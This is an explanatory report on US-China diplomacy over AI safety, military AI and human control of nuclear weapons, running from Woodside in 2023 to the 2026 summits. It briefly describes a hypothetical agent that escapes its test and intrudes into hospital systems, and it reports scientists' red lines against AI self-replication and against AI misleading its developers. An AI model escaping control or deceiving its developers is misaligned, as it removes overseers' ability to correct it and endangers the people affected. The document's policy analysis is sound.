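# US–China cooperation on AI safety and military AI: what has been agreed and how far it can be checked

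## What the two governments are trying to agree on

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both are bringing AI into their armed forces. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping opened official talks on the dangers in November 2023, and President Donald Trump resumed them with Xi in 2026. The results so far are a few summit statements, two United Nations resolutions, and a September 2026 agreement to set up an AI dialogue and a line of communication for AI incidents. None of these has the force of a treaty or lets either side inspect the other.

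### Three subjects under one name

Summit statements on AI tend to cover three subjects together: the safety of advanced civilian AI, the use of AI by armed forces, and the use of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons. After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House covered all three in consecutive sentences of one paragraph. They need to be considered separately because they involve different systems and different likely accidents.

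Civilian AI safety concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. People can misuse a model to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. A model can also cause damage by accident, or keep acting against its developers' instructions, which specialists call loss of human control. If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into American hospital systems, officials in Washington would see an intrusion from China and might have hours to decide whether someone had ordered it. A warning from Beijing would help, but Beijing would have to admit a failure and reveal something about the model. Negotiators have such cases in mind. A Chinese-language newspaper report, 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), described the talks as an attempt to reach a shared understanding of major risks such as out-of-control agents.

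Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from scheduling repairs and sifting intelligence to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Rivals cannot tell from the outside whether a system malfunctioned or followed an order. If an uncrewed patrol boat in the South China Sea mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires, for example, the crew on the other side cannot tell whether an officer chose to shoot. When machines on both sides react to each other within seconds, they may exchange fire several times before commanders find out. Software that doesn't control weapons can also do harm if it leads a general to believe that an exercise is the start of an invasion.

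Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The most obvious fear is a machine that launches missiles by itself, but AI can also be used earlier in the chain, to sort satellite images, judge whether a radar track is a missile or rank a leader's options. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. A leader who has a few minutes to decide and is shown a high-confidence AI assessment could keep formal control of the decision and still get it wrong. AI can also create danger without malfunctioning. If one side believes that the other's AI can find its submarines and mobile missiles, it has reason to disperse them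 or raise their alert level in a crisis, and the other side may read that as preparation to strike.

In 2026 different negotiators took on these subjects. The trade teams handled the general AI talks. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led delegations that discussed AI in New York in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the earlier round under Biden had followed diplomatic and scientific lines, while the new talks would probably lean towards trade matters such as export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.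 The two militaries are working separately on crisis communications. But Bessent, who has no authority over the armed forces, announced in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### From readout to treaty

Governments can record an understanding in several ways, and the form determines what a state owes afterwards.

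The weakest form is the readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting. Each side writes its own, and neither binds the other. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not include what Bessent described. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention the armed forces. The two governments can also use the same word to mean different things. Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared their readouts of the May 2026 summit and found that they did this with "stability", which both claimed.

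In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution in the UN General Assembly, which includes all member states. Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are non-binding recommendations. A state that co-sponsors a resolution formally adds its name to another state's draft. This creates no legal duty, but the state has publicly endorsed specific wording that other governments can cite.

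A political commitment is a public promise by governments that is not legally binding. A state that breaks one damages its reputation and makes the other side less willing to reciprocate. A recent example is the declaration that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The three said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

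A memorandum of understanding is usually more specific. Ministries or armed forces sign it, and it sets out procedures for who calls whom, on what line, how soon and about which events. Many are not legally binding, but they change what officers do day to day. The Pentagon and China's defence ministry signed two in 2014, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe behaviour when ships and aircraft meet. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed, without setting a date, to conclude another "as soon as possible" on crisis communication and prevention, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

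Washington and Beijing have not agreed to anything close to a treaty on AI. A treaty binds its parties under international law, and they must carry it out in good faith until it expires or they withdraw under its terms. The US Constitution also requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It expired in February 2026. Trump wants a successor that includes China, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) pointed out that Beijing has less motivation to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the US and Russia each have more than 5,000.

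### Promises with and without checks

Whether an agreement is legally binding is separate from whether it can be checked. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The convention lacked verification, which means gathering evidence good enough to judge whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Satellites, exchanges of data and inspectors at bases provided that evidence for missiles, but software inside a weapon is far harder to observe.

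Confidence-building measures are steps, such as a notification or an exchange of doctrine, that lower the risk that one side will misread the other without limiting either side's forces. They include the planned AI incident channel and much of what Bessent expects from the new dialogue. In a speech on 10 November 2026, he said the dialogue's purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Analysts cited by CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly argued that the September summit brought no breakthrough but set up working groups that could help keep disputes from escalating.

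A promise that nobody can check may still be worth having. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced, one after the other, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Large withdrawals followed, though American officials later complained that they could not tell how fully Russia had carried out its part.

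Such a promise can matter in three ways. The other side's planners know what to expect, so a departure is easier to notice. The promise can also become an order at home. Once a president has said that humans will decide on nuclear use, a general or an engineer has grounds to object to a design that would let a machine decide. In a crisis, the two governments can save time by starting from wording they have already agreed on. Such promises work best when each side would want to behave that way anyway, and they work badly when a secret breach would bring a large advantage or when one side's safety depends on the other's good faith.

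### Why restraint is hard even when both want it

A table with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Each government chooses either to hold back, for example by delaying a system until it has passed more tests, or to press ahead. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
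| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States presses ahead | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best when both hold back. Holding back alone is the worst outcome, because the rival takes the lead and the danger remains. Washington's best choice therefore depends on what it expects Beijing to do. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States, and pressing ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. An American official who puts the chance at one half will press ahead (2.5 against 2), and so will a Chinese official with the same doubts, though both would prefer mutual restraint. If better information raises the estimate to 0.8, holding back becomes the better choice (3.2 against 2.8), even though neither side's interests have changed. In this situation, which game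 theorists call a stag hunt, notifications, talks and believable promises can help a good deal.

Suppose instead that pressing ahead alone is worth 5, more than mutual restraint. Each side then does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve the problem, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would exploit it. The risk of detection can deter cheating. If the rival detects a breach with probability *d* and responds in time by pressing ahead as well, cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. This is less than the 4 that mutual restraint is worth if *d* is above one-third. Verification can therefore be imperfect, but it has to detect a breach before the cheater builds a lead that the other side cannot make up.

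Human control over nuclear use looks most like the stag hunt. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and a rival that handed the decision to one would gain little. Advanced civilian models look more like the prisoner's dilemma, at least as Trump sees them. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reported. The Shenzhen meeting took place amid new friction over US restrictions on AI chips, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

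Military AI is the disputed case. According to AsiaOne, Bessent argued that competition has nothing to do with a rule requiring human involvement before any major operation. He is probably right about the decision to start a war. But in a fight between drones, a weapon that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that does not, which creates a temptation to cheat. It is unclear whether his rule would cover such fights, because he said that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes but ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions".

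### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agree to open government talks on AI.
- 21 March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a US-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among the co-sponsors.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva.
- 1 July 2024: The General Assembly adopts a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, with the United States among the co-sponsors.
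- 16 November 2024: In Lima, Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 20 January 2025: Trump returns to office. The first AI dialogue under his administration comes only in September 2026, the month forecast in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
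- 20 September 2026: He Lifeng and Bessent's teams discuss AI in New York.
- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two sides agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year.
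- Mid-December 2026: Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

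## The first official talks and the two UN resolutions, November 2023 to July 2024

American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI and national security for four years before Biden and Xi put it on their agenda. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing began a Track II dialogue in October 2019, according to Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who later led the American team and spoke at a Brookings event (2025). Track II talks are held between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The teams met in neutral countries and continued through the pandemic and a change of American president. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the format is attractive because participants can look for overlaps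 in policy while their governments keep "total deniability".

### What the experts had settled

By the spring of 2024 the two teams had reached several understandings, which Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* set out a few weeks before the governments met. They agreed that weapons that use AI should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and comply with the laws of war, in particular the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that November. Chinese specialists had therefore accepted the idea in private before any Chinese leader endorsed it alongside an American one. This does not prove that the experts influenced the presidents, because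 the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

The experts had more trouble with vocabulary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries of a shared glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". For each term, they compared side by side the definitions that each government's agencies had published, so that readers could see where the meanings differed, and did not try to agree on a common one. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise helped the group to "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge".

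Xiao and Zhu of Tsinghua wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that growing strategic differences had slowed the discussions, and that the two countries might agree more easily on AI's effects on society than on military security. Tsinghua researchers made a similar case in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* and recommended discussing the use of AI against crime and terrorism.

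Computer scientists held their own talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. The conveners included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI development. They wrote that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or mislead its developers about whether it could do such things. So two months before American officials raised the fear that advanced AI might escape human control in talks with the Chinese government, some of China's best-known scientists had already endorsed it.

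### One sentence at Woodside

Both governments had publicly acknowledged the dangers of AI before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. China had published a Global AI Governance Initiative that autumn. Two weeks before the Woodside meeting, at a summit in Britain, China joined the United States, the European Union and some 25 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable models, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024).

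In the only sentence on AI in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirm that government talks should address the "risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI talks among the fields for "dialogue and cooperation" without mentioning risk. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls hurt China's legitimate interests, and his request for an "equal, fair and nondiscriminatory environment for Chinese businesses".

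Washington had presented the planned talks as being about the dangers of AI, while Beijing had presented them as cooperation. On the day of the announcements, Xi Jinping also asked for an end to restrictions on technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" and noted that nobody had explained the talks' format or scope. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold the first round, according to Sun and Liu's *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024). That month, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives the governments might create another forum for a "ritual airing of grievances".

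### The meeting in Geneva

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Beforehand, an American official said that the sides would exchange views on technical risks and on what each meant by "risk" and "safety", and that he expected no joint statement (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). China's Foreign Ministry described a wider agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua, 2024, *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*). The last item could include chips.

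Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. The rest of their delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

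The governments published separate accounts the next day. Both described a constructive exchange on the risks of AI and how each country manages them, but the accounts otherwise had little in common. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) stressed that AI systems must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and said the United States had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Watson did not elaborate. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, mentioned China's digital surveillance of its citizens and American lawmakers' worries about political deepfakes.

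Yang's department posted China's account on WeChat, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a translation. In it, China protested American "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI and called for the United Nations to take the leading role ("main channel" in the Chinese original) in governing the technology. Keaten and Chan pointed out that this could sideline the United States, which has more influence in smaller groups of allies.

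The American account omits China's protest about export controls, and the Chinese account omits the American accusation of misuse. They also differ on what came next. In the American account, only the United States affirms the need for open lines of communication. In the Chinese one, both sides recognise that AI carries risks and recommit themselves to what their presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Neither account gives a date for another meeting.

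The Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives a blunter account of the talks, based on four people who were in the room. The Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic, and the conversation soon turned to export controls. Sullivan said in the report that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He said they found loss of control "a bit abstract" because Chinese companies were busy applying AI in particular industries. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing was ever as ignorant of the risks as it claimed.

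The named witnesses are all American, and their high hopes are hard to reconcile with the official's promise of only an exchange of views. But the account agrees with the Chinese readout on the one point that can be compared, the protest over restrictions. The red lines that Chinese scientists had endorsed in March also support Remler's view, because they show that China had experts who took loss of control seriously. If Yang's delegation treated it as an academic matter, a lack of such experts was not the reason.

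It is unclear how much the two sides discussed military AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as focused on military applications, but neither side's readout mentions them, and neither delegation included the officials responsible for them. The Americans may still have raised nuclear weapons. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported just before the meeting that Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and the use of nuclear weapons.

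### Why no second round followed

Neither government has published a reason. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the conversation with Edelman and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda. The Brookings analysis of military AI at Geneva also cites a mismatch between the delegations, with American technology specialists facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The published lists support this for the chairs but less so for the other delegates, since Yang brought officials from the science ministry and the internet regulator. A Project Syndicate commentary interpreted the choice of Chhabra and Center as a sign that Washington wanted to discuss concrete risks that it could manage or regulate itself.

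Bad preparation explains why the first round of talks was disappointing better than it explains why no second round followed, because the two governments later agreed to another. When Sullivan met Wang near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, they agreed to hold it "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk.

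The US election probably also gave Beijing a reason to wait. Biden had left the presidential race in July, so any Chinese delegation that autumn would have been negotiating with officials who might be gone by January. Consistent with this, Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang accepted the need for cooperation but felt less urgency than the Americans and saw a longer-term process. The chip dispute was a further reason to wait. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that talks on AI could not be fully separated from the general state of relations, and it pointed to the protest in China's readout.

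Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested. The gap in official talks lasted more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. American and Chinese experts met in Thailand at about the time of the Geneva talks, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Another group, whose members included former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and former Chinese ambassador Cui Tiankai, held its second meeting by video in August 2024, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024).

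### Two resolutions without a vote

American and Chinese diplomats produced more visible results at the United Nations in New York. The United States filed its draft resolution on 11 March 2024 with 54 other states as sponsors, not yet including China. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March as resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). By then more than 120 other states had co-sponsored or backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The American representative told the Assembly that humanity must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us" and that her country had worked on the text with over 120 others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence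 towards Global Good*.

On 1 July, the Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), again without a vote. Chinese diplomats had held four rounds of consultations on it, and it had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

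The Assembly adopts a text without a vote when its president asks whether anyone objects and nobody does. The record then shows no state's position, so the only sign that the United States and China did more than stay silent is that each co-sponsored the other's text.

The two texts compare as follows.

| Subject | US-led text, 78/265 | China-led text, 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening resolve | Bridge the AI divides between and within countries | The same words, plus more cooperation on capacity-building |
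| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights; no call to stop using anything |
| Safety measures | Testing before release, reporting of incidents, labels on AI-made content, human oversight | A general aim of minimising risks |
| Help for developing countries | Funding, infrastructure, technical training | Most of the text: training courses, joint laboratories, AI centres |
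| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Business environment | Recognises a need to collaborate on a fair and non-discriminatory one | Calls on the international community to provide one |
| Role of the UN | Helps to build global consensus on safe AI | Central to development cooperation |
| Follow-up | No new task for anyone by a set date | A report by the Secretary-General |
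| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The American text is organised around "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, which it defines as reliable, explainable and respectful of human rights throughout their life, from design to decommissioning. The Chinese text uses the same phrase and most of the definition, but omits the requirement that systems preserve privacy. It also describes the dangers more mildly, referring in its preamble to "potential risks and challenges", where the American preamble lists discrimination, damage to the integrity of information, accidents and malicious actors.

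Almost all the practical safety measures are in the American resolution, in a list of 17 suggestions. Under these, governments would encourage developers to test systems before deployment and to let users and outsiders report faults, misuse and incidents. These reports would help developers fix their products, but the list does not suggest that governments warn each other.

China's text is mainly about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries build and use AI themselves. In it, the Assembly encourages richer states to share knowledge, train people and set up joint laboratories. Much of this is also in the American text. Under both, technology is transferred only "on mutually agreed terms", so neither commits a state to selling chips against its wishes.

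The Chinese resolution refers to non-discrimination in two senses. One paragraph concerns racism and bias in algorithms, and its wording is similar to the American text. Another concerns trade and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which is close to what Xi had requested at Woodside when he complained about export controls. Chinese commentators can cite this as a rebuke to Washington in a resolution that the United States co-sponsored. But the phrase was already in the American draft of 11 March, ten days before the American resolution was adopted. In that draft, the Assembly only recognises a need for governments, companies and others to work towards such an environment. American diplomats had probably accepted the phrase while they were collecting support, and rejecting their own words in July would have been awkward.

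China did not get everything it wanted either. At Geneva its officials had asked for the UN to take the leading role in governing AI, but the Assembly's resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation.

### Neither text covers military AI

Both resolutions explicitly exclude military AI. The American text defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as systems "in the non-military domain". The Chinese text goes further, stating in its preamble that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The American Society of International Law noted this exclusion in its summary of the Chinese text.

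Neither resolution supports the statements on nuclear weapons and military AI in the White House's Lima readout, though a quick reader could think so because the readout mentions the co-sponsorship right before them. A government could put AI in charge of its missiles without departing from either text. Separate UN resolutions deal with military AI, and the two countries' record on those is different.

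The resolutions also barely cover the dangers that the Geneva meeting was supposed to address. Neither covers pathogens or systems that escape human control, although the American representative spoke of "existential challenges" when she introduced the US resolution. They mostly concern development, because the drafters tied both texts to the UN's goals on poverty, health and education.

### Convergence or courtesy

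The two countries' support for each other's resolutions can be read as real agreement. The texts share whole phrases, and the Chinese one formally reaffirms the American one. China endorsed testing before release and human oversight of automated decisions, and the United States endorsed a Chinese plan for spreading AI to poorer countries. American diplomats had for years objected to slogans from Chinese politics in UN texts, such as "a community of shared future for mankind". The Chinese resolution, 78/311, contains none, which suggests that its drafters were willing to give something up to win American support.

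A sceptic would say both governments signed because it required nothing of them. The Assembly "encourages" and "calls upon" states to act, often "where appropriate" or in line with their own priorities. Each text had well over a hundred sponsors, so a great power would have drawn more attention by staying off the list than by joining it.

Even the clauses that might have constrained the US and China were worded too loosely to oblige either country to change its conduct. The US resolution calls on governments to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law, but two months after its adoption US officials were still accusing China of misusing AI. The Chinese resolution calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, but the US tightened its chip controls again in December 2024. Both governments could deny any inconsistency, since China maintains that its surveillance is lawful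 and the US maintains that its controls protect national security and do not discriminate.

The sceptical reading therefore explains the signatures better. The two governments did agree, but on a narrow set of issues over which they had little dispute, such as wider access to AI and the testing of civilian systems. Their agreement has some practical use, because negotiators who want a definition of trustworthy civilian AI can start from one that both governments have endorsed.

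### What became of the resolutions

The UN Secretary-General was the only person given a task with a deadline in either resolution. The General Assembly asked him to report on the obstacles that developing countries face in AI, but gave him no extra money to do so. As a follow-up to China's resolution, China and Zambia hosted a meeting that UN Web TV lists as the *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*.

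Both texts also referred to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology then under negotiation. World leaders adopted the compact in September 2024 and promised to create two bodies. One is a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly set up both in August 2025, again without a vote. The panel has 40 seats, and the dialogue's first two sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies are limited to civilian AI, and neither can inspect a laboratory or tell a government what to do.

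By then American policy had changed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

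## The Lima statement of November 2024

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Trump returned to office. They signed nothing on AI. Sullivan told reporters that evening that their statement on human control of nuclear weapons was the first of its kind by the United States and China (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*).

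### The readouts side by side

Three official texts record the understanding. The White House published a readout. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published China's readout in English as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and about three and a half hours later posted a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Their passages on AI compare as follows.

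| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks and UN resolutions | "Candid and constructive dialogue"; co-sponsorship | The same | The same |
| Risks and safety | "Address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "Deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Cooperation | "Promote AI for good for all" | The same | "Promote AI for good and for all" |
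| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision to use them | Leaders "stressed the need" for the same | Leaders "affirmed the need" for the same |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" when developing it |

The overview follows the American passage almost clause by clause. Two governments would be unlikely to write such similar sentences separately, so the delegations probably agreed on the wording before the presidents met. When a reporter said this to Sullivan, he did not dispute it. Xi therefore probably accepted the two points that the Chinese readout omits. But fewer people in China will have seen those points, because the readout was the version that Xinhua distributed and local governments reposted.

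The Chinese original, filed from Lima by the Xinhua correspondents Han and Yang, covers AI in a single sentence, which ends with the clause 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The ministry's English version translates this as a need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Read literally, the Chinese could also mean that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control nuclear use. The official translation shows that Beijing intends the first meaning, and the difference has little practical effect.

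More importantly, the sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI in the White House readout or in the English version of the Chinese one, so readers have to infer the connection from the rest of the paragraph. The Chinese overview puts nuclear weapons and military AI in one sentence and calls for human control, but does not contrast that control with control by AI. Xinhua's English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), does make the contrast, with the presidents calling for human control "instead of AI" over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

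### What the three claims cover

The statement's language on risk and safety covers AI in general. It repeats what Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside a year earlier and sets no date for another round of talks.

The statement's wording on military AI covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it gives no criteria for judging what is prudent. If a navy fielded an armed drone after two years of trials, it could call that responsible while a rival that met the drone at sea called it reckless, and neither could use the text to prove the other wrong.

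The nuclear sentence has more content, because a government that let software order a launch would clearly contradict it. But it covers only the decision to *use* nuclear weapons, not decisions to raise their alert level, disperse them or choose their targets. The leaders also affirmed a "need" for human control, which is weaker than promising to keep it. Sullivan told reporters that the readout would present an agreement, but its passage on AI does not use the word "agreement".

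"Maintain" implies that in both countries humans already control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand that decision to a machine. His longer-term worry was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

### How the nuclear sentence came about

The United States had adopted the principle well before Lima. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised Congress and the president, recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control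 and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Biden's nuclear policy review repeated the commitment that October.

This is a much broader commitment than the one at Lima, which covers only the decision itself. "Informing" extends it to the sensors and analysts behind a decision, and "executing" extends it to the people who carry the decision out.

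In May 2024 a senior American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the three allies' commitment, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*. That September about 60 states endorsed a text with the longer formula at a summit on military AI in Seoul, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The shorter sentence at Lima was probably as much as Beijing would accept.

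Chinese officials were wary of nuclear talks of any kind. They held one round of arms control consultations with the United States in November 2023, then suspended them in July 2024 in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. They argue that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. They also prefer a mutual promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which China has made unilaterally and the United States refuses to make. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described months of reported Chinese resistance before the summit.

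About three weeks before Lima, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. An accompanying framework barred American agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. This restriction was broader than the one the United States was asking Xi to endorse.

Sullivan declined to explain why Beijing had agreed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today." Chinese specialists had accepted the principle in unofficial talks by that spring, so the idea was no longer new to Beijing. Beijing may also have found it easier to accept a single sentence at a farewell meeting, with no talks about arsenals attached, than to enter a negotiation.

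### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

A nuclear state goes through roughly six steps between detecting the first sign of an attack and launching a retaliatory strike. AI could take over much of the work at five of them without violating the literal wording of the Lima statement.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites look for the heat of missile engines; radars track objects in flight | Pick faint signals out of the background |
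| Warning | Software and duty crews judge whether a signal looks like a launch | Label it a missile, a space launch or a fault |
| Assessment | Commanders compare sources and judge whether an attack is under way | Merge the sources into one probability |
| Advice | Officers brief the leader on the options and their likely results | Rank the options and predict the enemy's reply |
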